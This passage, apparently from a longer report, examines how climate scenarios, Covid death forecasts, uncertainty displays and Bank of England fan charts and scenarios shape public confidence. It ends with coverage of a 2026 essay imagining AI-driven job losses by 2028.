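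In the same model, current policies lead to about 2.9°C of warming if governments neither strengthen nor weaken them, which is 1.7°C less than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather estimates that only about 0.7°C of this gap comes from real progress on emissions, and he attributes the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been a likely outcome. If he is right, someone who took SSP5-8.5 as a forecast of a world without that progress expected about 1°C too much warming. His estimate is rough, but it is the closest thing in this dispute to a measure of over-belief.

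The new set still has no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have made probabilistic projections of emissions, but say these require judgements that aren't widely shared among their colleagues. This is a milder objection than Grübler and Nakicenovic's, since it treats odds as disputed rather than meaningless. The group does require every scenario to be "plausible", meaning that its chance of occurring isn't negligible, and it expects the extreme scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

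The Medium scenario assumes that current policies continue, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely one. Readers who want a forecast may well do so anyway because of its name and middle position. They would probably be less wrong than the people who chose RCP8.5, but they too would be adding a probability that the designers declined to give.

The change soon became political. On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had admitted no such thing and hadn't developed RCP8.5. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, described the new set as a routine replacement that researchers had planned for years. A projection isn't wrong just because its assumptions don't come true. But "business as usual" sounds like a forecast, so people who had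 heard RCP8.5 described that way for a decade could easily think its retirement meant the forecast had failed.

### Ranges and admissions of ignorance

Scientists can also express uncertainty as a range, without saying how likely each part of it is. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested how people respond to such ranges in a 2019 experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. According to Stanford News (2019), the researchers randomly assigned participants to read a prediction of sea-level rise that gave only the most likely rise, the most likely rise and the worst case, or the most likely rise and both the worst and best cases. In the last version, the rise would be about 4 feet but could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Reacting to Predictions*. Some participants in each group also read that storm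 surges are unpredictable, so scientists can't quantify the full effects of the rise.

The full range increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message compared with the single figure, but adding only the worst case didn't. SciCommBites' *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* reports that the statement about storm surges eliminated the benefit of the full range, and that this combination had the lowest acceptance of all six messages. The statement made no difference when people had read only the single figure or the worst case.

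People were least accepting of the message that disclosed the most uncertainty, even though storm surges really are hard to predict. A range may give the impression that scientists know the limits of what could happen, and admitting ignorance then undoes that impression. Scientists who wanted only to be trusted would therefore have a reason to leave the admission out. The experiment had no benchmark for how much trust was warranted, so it can't show which group trusted the scientists too much. The range also omits probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a rise of 7 feet has a 1% chance or a 20% chance.

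### Pictures of future floods

A realistic picture of a flooded street can't easily show a range at all, because the artist has to choose one water level.

Stephen Sheppard, a landscape planner at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues showed residents of Delta, a low-lying municipality near Vancouver, computer-generated views of local neighbourhoods under different climate futures, including some with flooding. Participants generally became more concerned and more supportive of local action. They had also seen maps and heard from researchers, so the pictures may not explain the whole change.

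In a Dutch laboratory experiment published in 2013, Ruud Zaalberg and Cees Midden let people experience a simulated dike breach in an interactive 3D world. These participants were more motivated to look for information, evacuate and buy flood insurance than people who saw non-interactive material.

More vivid pictures don't always lead to more action. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found in 2009 that frightening images of climate change caught people's attention but often made them feel helpless or see the problem as remote. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2024 that maps of future sea-level rise made San Francisco Bay Area residents less concerned on average. Unlike a picture of a flooded street, a map can show which areas stay dry, so some people can see that the water won't reach them. Neither study shows whether pictures make people overestimate the probability of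 a flood, because both mainly measured concern, motivation and support for action.

Sheppard saw the risk of misleading people and proposed a code of ethics for landscape visualization in *Guidance for crystal ball gazers* (2001). Under the code, pictures should be accurate, clear and representative of the views people would really have, and their makers should disclose the likely error and explain their assumptions. Presenters should also avoid sales techniques and not seek a particular response from the audience.

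By 2005 Sheppard was willing to use such pictures to persuade, because he thought climate change was urgent and public awareness was lagging. He accepted drama as long as the makers disclosed what they had done and could defend it scientifically. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier rule against seeking a particular response. A defensible picture can still mislead if it shows the worst flood consistent with the science and viewers take it as typical. Showing the same street at the bottom, middle and top of the projected range would reduce that danger, although people might still remember the most dramatic picture best.

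### Storylines that ask "what if?"

Some climate scientists now defend storylines without probabilities for a different purpose. In 2018 the meteorologist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues defined a *physical climate storyline* as a physically consistent account of a past or plausible future event, with no probability assigned in advance. Researchers might simulate a past storm over a warmer ocean to see how much more rain falls. They ask what would follow if the storm happened again, without estimating how likely that is.

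One reason to present separate storylines is that averages can hide the outcomes people need to prepare for. Suppose half the climate models project that a region will get 20% wetter and half that it will get 20% drier. The average is no change, which none of the models projects. A planner given one wet storyline and one dry one can prepare for both. Storylines also let her start from a known weakness, such as a reservoir that would run short after three dry years, and work backwards to the weather that would cause trouble.

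Shepherd and colleagues also argue that people understand risk more readily through events than through probabilities. That is probably true, but it is also why stories can make people overestimate how likely an event is. Storylines are safest when users judge an event's consequences separately from its likelihood. Suppose a water company learns from a drought storyline that three dry years would cost it £200 million, and that a £10 million pipeline would prevent the loss. The pipeline is worth building, on average, if the chance of such a drought during its lifetime is above 5%. The storyline is good evidence for the size of the loss, but the company needs other evidence to judge whether the chance is above 5%.

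## Does showing uncertainty keep trust in proportion? Evidence from epidemic forecasts

The climate scenarios left readers to guess how likely each future was. Forecasters can help by publishing a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. A wide interval ought to make readers less sure of the number in the middle. In March 2020, governments received two sets of figures for the Covid epidemic within ten days of each other, and only one included prediction intervals.

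### Two forecasts in March 2020

On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the virus, which the team considered unlikely. Its report was a PDF with tables and plain line charts, and the headline figures had no prediction intervals. The British total ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 depending on how many people the researchers assumed each case infects, but that range doesn't include uncertainty about the rest of the model.

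Ten days later the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published forecasts for every American state on a public website. Each chart showed the central forecast as a line and the 95% interval as a shaded band. Assuming social distancing continued, IHME forecast 81,114 American deaths over the next four months, with an interval of 38,242 to 162,106. Its interval for the peak shortage of hospital beds was about 8,000 to 251,000.

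IHME had displayed a lot of uncertainty. Its paper *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) notes that hospital planners will want to plan for the higher values in the range, but politicians didn't always do so. In April, IHME lowered its central forecast to around 60,000 deaths, and President Trump began citing roughly that number. According to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* (James, Salomon and colleagues, 2021), the IHME model reportedly influenced White House deliberations while epidemiologists were criticizing it as too optimistic. US deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 125,000 by 1 July.

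### How IHME's intervals performed

IHME's first national interval, published in March, did better than its April headline. American deaths passed 150,000 in July, near the top of the interval but still inside it. The shorter-range intervals did much worse. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) compares several models' predictions for New York State with the deaths that followed. Actual deaths fell outside the 95% interval for 45.7% of the predictions IHME made between 24 and 31 March for 1 to 14 days ahead, when this should have happened for only about 5%. Across the country, 51% to 76% of states had daily death counts outside the initial model's intervals.

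The problem was partly the shape of the curve. IHME's first model assumed that total deaths up to day t would follow

D(t) = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where erf is a standard S-shaped function, p is the final total, β is the date of the peak and α is how quickly the epidemic rises and falls. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve, which is a symmetrical bell. The intervals allowed for a higher bell, a later one or a wider one. They didn't allow for a curve that wasn't a bell, such as a long plateau or a second rise.

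Because the model's bell-shaped curves always return to zero, its forecasts for the summer showed very little uncertainty. In March, IHME forecast that daily deaths would fall below 10 between 31 May and 6 June, a one-week window more than two months away. In July, the country still had roughly 800 deaths a day. *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* reports that IHME expected daily deaths in Arizona to start falling after 4 May. They kept rising, and by the end of July the state's total deaths were above the forecast's shaded uncertainty band.

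Like a website's sliders, IHME's uncertainty band covered the model's parameters but not its structure, so a reader could have understood the band perfectly and still been far too confident.

IHME revised the model several times. Its intervals contained more of the actual outcomes after it widened them in April, then fewer after a new version narrowed them in early May. In July, according to *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, it started making its projections depend on government policy. By 18 September it had three projections for 1 January 2021: about 446,000 deaths if states relaxed their rules, 263,000 if everyone wore masks, and 378,000 in a scenario between those two. The first two differed by over 180,000 deaths because of an assumption about behaviour, which a single line and band would have hidden.

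Other teams had trouble too. In New York, the share of death counts that fell outside the University of Texas model's 95% intervals rose from 14.6% for forecasts one day ahead to 67.5% for forecasts two weeks ahead. An ensemble of many teams' models did better, and James and colleagues report that the true number of American deaths mostly fell within its 95% interval.

### Was it the website?

The history can't show that IHME's charts made officials overconfident, because Imperial's plain PDF was at least as influential. On the day it came out, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and a lockdown followed a week later. Officials already had reason to listen to Ferguson's team, since he sat on the government's scientific advisory group, and they had to decide quickly.

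IHME's forecasts also met an urgent need. Officials in Hawaii were considering whether to convert hotels or a convention centre into hospitals. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* reports that they turned to IHME's website because they had no other guidance or tools and few epidemiologists to advise them. Putting a forecast for each state online is a choice about presentation, but Hawaii benefited from having access to a forecast, which would have been better than nothing however the chart looked.

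The state charts may still have seemed to rest on more local data than they did. For states with fewer than five deaths, including Hawaii, IHME estimated hospital demand with a ratio taken from the seven American locations with the most cases. An uncertainty band around Hawaii's forecast doesn't show that this important ratio came from other places.

The message may also have mattered. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, most early forecasts came from models of how infection spreads, which projected millions of deaths if no countermeasures were taken. IHME's central estimate was far lower, partly because it assumed countermeasures, and officials may have preferred it. Experiments can separate the effect of the display from the effects of the source, timing and message.

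### One line, one band or many lines

In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) report three online experiments with 1,299 Americans during the pandemic. The experiments used real forecasts of American Covid deaths from a public hub that collected predictions from over 50 research groups.

In the first experiment, 200 people each saw 16 charts in random order. One chart showed only the median of a group of forecasts, one showed a 95% interval around that median, and the others showed between 2 and 15 separate forecasts as lines. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100, then predicted whether weekly deaths would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next two weeks.

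Participants trusted the 95% interval most and the single median second. Among the charts with several lines, they trusted the one with two forecasts least, and trust rose with the number of forecasts until it levelled off somewhere between six and nine. Half the participants saw the charts in colour and half in grey, and the grey charts got ratings about 5 points higher. Song and colleagues had found that people considered coloured bars more credible, so colour does not reliably raise or lower trust.

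The second experiment had 299 people. Some saw charts with an added best-case forecast, some saw an added worst case, and a base group saw neither. The researchers chose forecasts whose spread roughly matched the 95% interval, because the separate lines in the first experiment had covered a different range. The table compares some of the charts with the 95% interval. Trend predictions run from −1 (decrease) to 1 (increase). Deaths fell, so a negative difference means people's answers were closer to what happened.

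| Chart | Trust, experiment 1 | Trend, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 (base group) | Trend, experiment 2 (all groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | −10.5 | 0.00 | −9.1 | −0.07 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −0.12 | −21.6 | −0.67 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −0.68 | −11.8 | −0.75 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −0.54 | −13.6 | −0.85 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −0.49 | −19.5 | −0.86 |

The finding that trust levels off as more forecasts are shown is less certain than the preference for simple charts. In the base group, trust peaked at seven forecasts and was lower at 15, with no clear plateau. When the charts included an extreme forecast, trust did level off, after seven lines with the best case and after five with the worst. It may have levelled off partly because the lines were hard to tell apart. In the second experiment, fewer than half of the participants could count the lines to within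 one on most charts with 12 or more.

Participants' explanations also conflicted. About 14% wrote that they trusted charts more when the charts showed more forecasts, and about 6% wrote that they trusted them less. One person trusted charts with many models because they seemed thorough, and charts with a single model because they seemed certain.

Although the 95% interval was designed to show uncertainty, it left about as few people unsure of the trend as the median alone. In the base group, 5 of 99 people answered "unsure" when they saw the interval, 6 when they saw only the median, and 49 when they saw two forecasts. When the researchers added one extreme line to the interval, 20 to 24 people in 100 became unsure.

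### Did the interval mislead people?

The 95% interval and the median led to the worst predictions of the trend. Padilla and colleagues treat "decrease" as the right answer because weekly deaths fell by 32.4%, from 8,457 to 5,716. But that is only one outcome. The second week also included Thanksgiving, when many states report deaths late, so part of the drop may not have been real.

The interval and the single line shared the same median, so it isn't surprising that people made the same predictions from both. If that median was level or rising, someone who read the chart correctly and believed it would have given the wrong answer because the forecast was wrong.

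The choice of forecasts matters too. In the first experiment, adding a fifth forecast to a chart with four moved people's predictions by 0.73 towards "decrease". This large change most likely happened because the fifth forecast pointed down. Showing several forecasts gave readers new information as well as a new format, so the results don't isolate the effect of presentation. They do show that people most trusted the charts that gave the least information about how much forecasters disagreed.

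### The same band with a different label

People may have trusted the interval because its label contained a high percentage. In the third experiment, 800 people each saw one chart with the same band, labelled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Average trust was 50.7 for the 25% label, 52.9 for 50%, 70.3 for 95% and 66.5 for 99%.

The label affected trust, which was almost 20 points lower at 25% than at 95%. But people didn't distinguish between 25% and 50%, or between 95% and 99%.

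The difference between those labels is large. Suppose a band runs from 9,000 to 11,000 deaths and the forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution.

| Label on the band | Implied standard deviation | Range that would contain 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 510 | 9,000 to 11,000 |
| 50% | 1,480 | 7,100 to 12,900 |
| 25% | 3,140 | 3,850 to 16,150 |

A reader who mistakes the 25% band for the 50% band underestimates the spread by more than half, and one who mistakes it for the 95% band underestimates it by a factor of six.

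Still, a 25% interval that contains the outcome a quarter of the time is well calibrated, and someone could reasonably trust its makers as much as the makers of a 95% interval. Padilla and colleagues show that people respond unevenly to the label. They would have learned more about whether people believe forecasts too strongly by asking participants how likely deaths were to fall outside the interval.

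People misread other uncertainty bands as well. In 2016 Ian Ruginski and colleagues tested how people read the cone that American forecasters draw around a hurricane's predicted path. Participants expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they mistook uncertainty about the storm's path for the storm's size.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

If someone has no reason to prefer either of two forecasts, she should weight them about equally. Suppose one gives a 10% chance that a hospital will run out of beds and the other gives 50%. Her own estimate should be about 30%. If she picks the forecast that looks better and ignores the other, she will end up at 10% or 50%, and the disagreement won't have made her any less sure.

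In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of display in two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but many others chose a single forecast as the most likely outcome, a "winner-takes-all" approach. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed or the caps at the ends of an interval.

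Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, found that people who saw several forecasts gave the worst case more weight than the best case. That can be sensible when a disaster would do great harm, but the extra weight should affect what people do about a risk rather than how likely they think it is.

A designer with 40 forecasts also has to decide how many to draw. *Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce clutter without replacing all the forecasts with one band. In the most successful design, a computer sorted the forecasts into eight groups by where they ended and drew one from each. Participants saw real Covid forecasts from five dates, described only as deaths from "a type of disease". They clicked on the chart to predict the number of deaths in four weeks, then saw the true number and rated their surprise.

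The first experiment had 695 people, and the second, which checked the result, had 389. Showing the eight selected forecasts instead of every forecast reduced the average error by about 16% in the first experiment and 11% in the second. People were also about 9 points less surprised on a 100-point scale. The reduction in error only just reached statistical significance in the second experiment (p = 0.049), but the reduction in surprise was clear in both.

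Part of the benefit may come from making outliers more prominent. One unusual forecast out of 40 is 2.5% of the lines on the full chart, but if it forms its own group, it becomes one of eight lines, or 12.5%. This helps when the consensus is wrong, and most of the forecasts closely matched what happened in only one of the five datasets. With more reliable forecasts, the same design could make unlikely outcomes seem too likely.

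Designers could correct for this by drawing a line thicker or darker when it represents more forecasts. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) tested both methods on charts with nine forecasts and found that neither made people worse at perceiving the overall distribution. Zou and colleagues used darker lines for the more common paths in a more elaborate chart that joined groups of forecasts at each date, but some participants concentrated on those paths and discounted the rest.

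Trust was a poor guide to which designs worked. Trust ratings were similar for most designs, and in the second experiment people gave the lowest ratings to a version of that elaborate chart without the dark lines. Yet that version led them to give the most accurate ranges, mostly because they made their ranges wider.

### Hypothetical outcome plots

A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from a forecast. The viewer notices how often something happens across the frames instead of interpreting an uncertainty band.

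Animating possible outcomes is most useful for comparing two uncertain quantities. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 deaths in city A and 120 in city B, each with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% intervals, 61 to 139 and 81 to 159, overlap so much that a reader might think the cities are about equally likely to have more deaths. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, B has a 76% chance of having more. In an animation, B would be higher in about three frames out of four.

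An animation can also show whether two quantities rise and fall together. If the cities' epidemics are closely linked, with a correlation of 0.8, the chance that B has more deaths rises to 94%. The intervals would look the same as before, but in the animation the two death counts would move together and B's would nearly always be higher.

In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared these animations with error bars and violin plots (which show a distribution as a shape). People judged the relationships between two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, the three displays did about equally well. In 2019, Alex Kale and colleagues reported that people using the animations could tell which of two trends had produced ambiguous data from weaker evidence than people using static displays could.

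The researchers knew the true probabilities in these experiments, so they could measure accuracy and not just trust. But viewers have to watch an animation long enough to judge a probability well. Someone who sees 20 frames of the two independent cities will usually see B ahead in 12 to 19 of them, so she could conclude that its chance of being ahead was as low as 60% or as high as 95%. The students who drew simulated investment returns had the same problem with rare losses. An animation also shows only the outcomes its model allows, so every frame from IHME's first model would have shown a bell curve.

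### Ranges and vague warnings

Authors who worry that a numerical range will reduce trust may prefer a general warning in words. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues compared the two in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which describes five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

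People noticed the uncertainty in both forms, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This fits the sea-level experiment by Howe and colleagues, in which giving a full range raised trust and adding an unquantified warning about storm surges removed the gain.

Readers can see from a range of 4.1% to 4.5% how far off a figure might be, but they have to guess when told only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". The vague warning may reduce trust more because readers imagine a larger error. It can therefore seem candid and lower readers' confidence without bringing that confidence closer to what the evidence supports.

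These experiments mostly used figures about the present or the past, and a forecast's range is usually less certain than a statistician's margin of error. A forecaster who gives a range he can't justify might keep trust he doesn't deserve.

### A chance of winning or a share of the vote

Two accurate numbers from the same forecast can also leave people with different levels of confidence. An election forecaster might expect a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard deviation of 2 points. She needs more than 50% to win, so her chance of winning is about 84%.

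In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that people were more certain about who would win when they saw a probability of winning than when they saw a projected share of the vote. Many also confused the two numbers. In an election game where voting cost money, people were less likely to vote when the probability was lopsided, but the projected vote share had no such effect.

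Greater certainty can be justified. In the example, a reader who sees the 52% vote share and concludes that the race is a toss-up is too unsure, and seeing the 84% chance of winning would correct that. A reader who sees 84% and treats the result as settled is too sure, since the candidate loses about one time in six. A reader who mistakes 84% for the vote share expects a landslide. Showing both numbers, with a label explaining each, gives readers a chance to notice this last mistake.

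The result about voting is worrying even if readers understand the probability, because a lopsided forecast can become less accurate if it keeps the leader's supporters at home. IHME's optimistic forecasts could also have become less accurate if they encouraged states to relax restrictions early, although nobody has isolated that effect.

### Which displays lower unwarranted confidence?

A display should make people less confident when a forecast is less certain, without making them distrust everything. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with maps of American states. Of the 161 participants, 82 saw ordinary maps with a circle for each state's value. The rest saw maps with fuzzier circles for less certain values, and each rated maps with mostly low, mostly moderate and mostly high uncertainty.

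Trust fell as the maps became fuzzier. The odds of a higher trust rating were 53% lower for maps with moderate uncertainty, and 68% lower for maps with high uncertainty, than for maps with mostly low uncertainty. Maps with mostly low uncertainty didn't differ significantly from maps with none. Participants doubted the accuracy of the fuzzy maps, but didn't rate them as significantly more or less "honest" or "fair".

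This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment with relabelled bands, perhaps because people saw several levels of uncertainty and could compare them. Each participant in the relabelling experiment saw only one band with one label. But the researchers assigned the uncertainty levels in this experiment artificially, and fuzziness has no exact numerical meaning, so it can't show whether trust fell by the right amount.

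The evidence for lowering unwarranted confidence is weakest for the 95% band. In the Covid experiments, people trusted it more than any other chart, and hardly anyone was unsure after seeing it. Vague verbal warnings lower confidence, but by an arbitrary amount. The evidence is better for hypothetical outcome plots and small sets of separate forecasts, which improved people's estimates of known probabilities or later outcomes.

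No display can show uncertainty that the forecaster left out. If 45.7% of outcomes fall outside a forecaster's 95% intervals, and his errors are normally distributed around the central forecast, the intervals need to be about 2.6 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes. Readers can't tell from the chart that the intervals are too narrow, however well they understand it, but they could tell from a record of how often outcomes fell outside earlier intervals.

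Forecasts from several independent teams reveal some of the missing uncertainty, because teams that build their models differently will often disagree, but the models can also all err in the same direction. James and colleagues describe a comparison of ten models of HIV in South Africa with a later national survey. For some outcomes the models' estimates were spread around the survey's result, but for others most or all of them were too high or too low. A chart of all ten forecasts would have appeared to show the uncertainty openly, even though the true value could still have been outside their range.

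## How have banks, investors and regulators dealt with persuasive financial forecasts?

The Bank of England sets interest rates partly based on an inflation forecast, which it has published since 1993. Its first chart showed a central line inside a blue band, which extended above and below the line by the average error of the Bank's forecasts over the previous ten years. Inflation could be expected to fall inside the band just over half the time.

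Readers saw more certainty in the Bank of England's inflation chart than was warranted. According to *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 account by Bank staff Britton, Fisher and Whitley, the chart encouraged people to concentrate on the central line, so small changes in it got too much attention. People also often misread the edges of the band as the limits of where inflation could go. In February 1996 the Bank switched to a *fan chart*, which surrounds the forecast line with shaded prediction intervals that widen with time.

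### How the Bank drew the fan

To draw the fan, the Bank's policymakers (from 1997, its Monetary Policy Committee) first agreed on a central projection, which was the mode, or single most likely inflation rate, at each date. They then based the fan's width on the previous ten years of forecast errors, widening or narrowing it if they thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past. They also judged whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the central projection.

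In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and gave their customers windfalls. The Bank of England thought people would probably spend only a small part of the money in the first year. If that was wrong, they were much more likely to spend more than less.

Staff turned such risks into numbers by running their economic model on the alternative assumption and multiplying the resulting change in the forecast by the assumption's probability. If faster spending had a 30% chance and would add 1 percentage point to inflation, the mean forecast would be 0.3 points above the mode. The Bank then fitted a bell curve that spreads further on one side of its peak. If the mode is 2% and the standard deviation is 0.8 points below it and 1.2 points above it, the mean is about 2.3% and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%.

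The Bank coloured the central strip deep red and gave it a 10% chance of containing the outcome. It added pairs of paler strips, each pair adding another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. Inflation should therefore have landed outside the fan about one time in ten.

The darkest shade marks the most likely values, which is logical. But this puts the strongest colour on a central strip that inflation should fall outside nine times out of ten, even though the Bank introduced the chart to draw attention away from the centre.

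### Why Bernanke wanted to drop it

After large forecast errors during and after the pandemic, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the Bank's fan charts.

He found that the public, the media and the markets still usually paid most attention to the central forecast. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the fan charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and news reports rarely showed them. This evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't show what readers believed after looking at a chart.

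Bernanke also thought that past errors were a defensible starting point, but that the committee's adjustments to the fan's width and skew had little or no basis in data and conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee adjusted the inflation, growth and unemployment fans without systematically working out how a change in one should affect the others, which would have taken hundreds of simulations to do properly.

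Readers can also misread a fan chart if they overlook the assumptions behind it. The Bank's central forecast is a projection that assumes interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices and the government will stick to its announced policies. In August 2022 the Bank projected high inflation and a long recession. It assumed the government would do nothing more about household energy bills, which hardly anyone expected. Someone who read the chart as a forecast would have been too pessimistic, even if they understood the shading.

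Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to publish its record of forecast errors, describe the main risks in words and add alternative scenarios. It would still publish a central forecast, but less prominently.

### Scenarios in place of a forecast

The Bank of England accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. In November 2025 it added a section on risks and scenarios to its quarterly report, as Reuters' *Bank of England to explain rates decisions in more detail from November* (2025) had reported it would. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, reviewed how past forecasts had performed.

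In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had suggested, replacing its single forecast with three scenarios because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, later compared them with the forecast the Bank would normally have published, which he called Scenario T. The table draws on his speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026).

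| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | Where Taylor places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market futures | Weakest | Near the middle |
| T (unpublished in April) | Follow market futures | As in recent forecasts | Between A and B |
| B | Stay high for longer | As in recent forecasts | Near the middle |
| C | Rise sharply | Strongest | In the upper tail |

The Bank's staff set the energy prices in Scenario C at about the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, so prices had roughly a 5% chance of going higher. The scenario also needs unusually strong effects on wages. If those had a 50% chance of following such high energy prices, the chance of both would be about 2.5%. On that assumption, a reader who took "95th percentile" to describe the whole scenario would have thought it twice as likely as it was.

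Taylor warned that if the Bank doesn't state a central view, others will supply one. He also cited former committee member Charles Goodhart's worry that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as the forecast. The designers of the new climate scenarios have the same worry about their Medium scenario. According to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026), Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, thought scenarios made a collective view harder to reach because they encouraged each committee member to look for their own. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, some former members defended scenarios as the best approach for such uncertain times.

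The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back a central projection, described as "a reasonable baseline", alongside two scenarios. Inflation in that projection reaches around 5% by mid-2027, whereas in April's Scenario A it peaked at a little over 3.5%. Anyone who had adopted Scenario A as their forecast would have had to revise it considerably within seven months.

### Testing the fan chart

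In July 2026 the Bank published experiments that partly contradict Bernanke. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, first showed invented inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. Both groups rated a single line easiest to understand, averaging 4.9 out of 7 among the public and 6.2 among the experts. Fan charts came second, at 4.1 and 5.8. A new "speedometer" display did badly with both groups.

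The easiest chart, a single line, was also misleading. It contains no information about uncertainty, so the right answer to "how much uncertainty does this chart show?" was "can't tell". Half the public gave that answer, and the other half thought the line showed little uncertainty. Many people also saw little uncertainty in dot plots, which showed nine forecasters' separate predictions. Those dots only show how much the forecasters disagree. With fan charts, most answers were around "moderately uncertain".

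In the second experiment, 1,600 people predicted inflation, saw a central bank forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and revised their predictions. They then learned that the bank had been wrong, revised again, and saw an updated forecast in the same format. They earned money for accurate predictions.

At first, the single line pulled people's expectations slightly closer to the bank's forecast than the fan chart did. When the forecast missed, expectations moved away from it, especially if the error was large and took inflation further from its target. This shift was smaller among people who had seen the fan chart.

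McMahon and colleagues describe this as an insurance policy for the bank's reputation. People who see the band may also be updating sensibly. If the bank forecasts 2% inflation and the result is 3.5%, someone who saw a 90% band from 0% to 4% has learned little about the bank's competence, because the band allowed for a miss of that size. Someone who saw only a line can't tell whether the miss was ordinary or unusually bad. But a bank could also protect its reputation dishonestly by drawing the band too wide, so keeping its reputation after a miss doesn't show that the bank deserved to.

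The public consistently underestimated how uncertain inflation was, and fan charts brought people's own ranges closer to realistic benchmarks. A fan covering 90% of outcomes helped more than one covering 70%. These findings bear most directly on over-belief, and they are better evidence for interval displays than the Covid experiments provided, because the researchers asked people how uncertain they were instead of how much they trusted the chart.

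Bernanke and McMahon's team could both be right, because fan charts may work well for the few people who look at them. The experiments ensured that participants saw the chart, whereas newspaper readers may not see it. The experiments also didn't test scenarios, so they can't show whether the Bank gained or lost by switching to them.

They also do not solve the problem of choosing the numbers. Millard (2026) examined the fan charts of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British forecasting institute. He concluded that fans based on past errors are still useful and that surveys can help set their width, but that there is no convincing way to set their skew. This supports Bernanke's criticism of the skew, but not his conclusion that the whole chart should be dropped.

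### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the essay "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, and his co-author Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic disaster. In the opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say its sole purpose is to explore a neglected possibility.

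In the story, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. Those who lose their jobs stop spending, so the consumer economy shrinks even as output keeps rising. Software companies owned by private equity default on their debts, and well-paid homeowners begin to miss payments in a $13 trillion mortgage market. By June 2028 American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

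The memo form allows some very specific details. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) recounts that the memo presents the 10.2% as news, 0.3 points above what was expected. A real report in June 2028 would have a figure like that, but nobody in 2026 could have any basis for it, so it adds only realism.

Several writers treated Citrini's scenario as a prediction despite its label. Invezz's headline presented the 38% fall as something that would happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, warned that investors could start treating the scenario as fact as it spread between their phones. Two days later, in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), he wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". The economist Paul Krugman described the essay as a scenario but then discussed what it "predicts".

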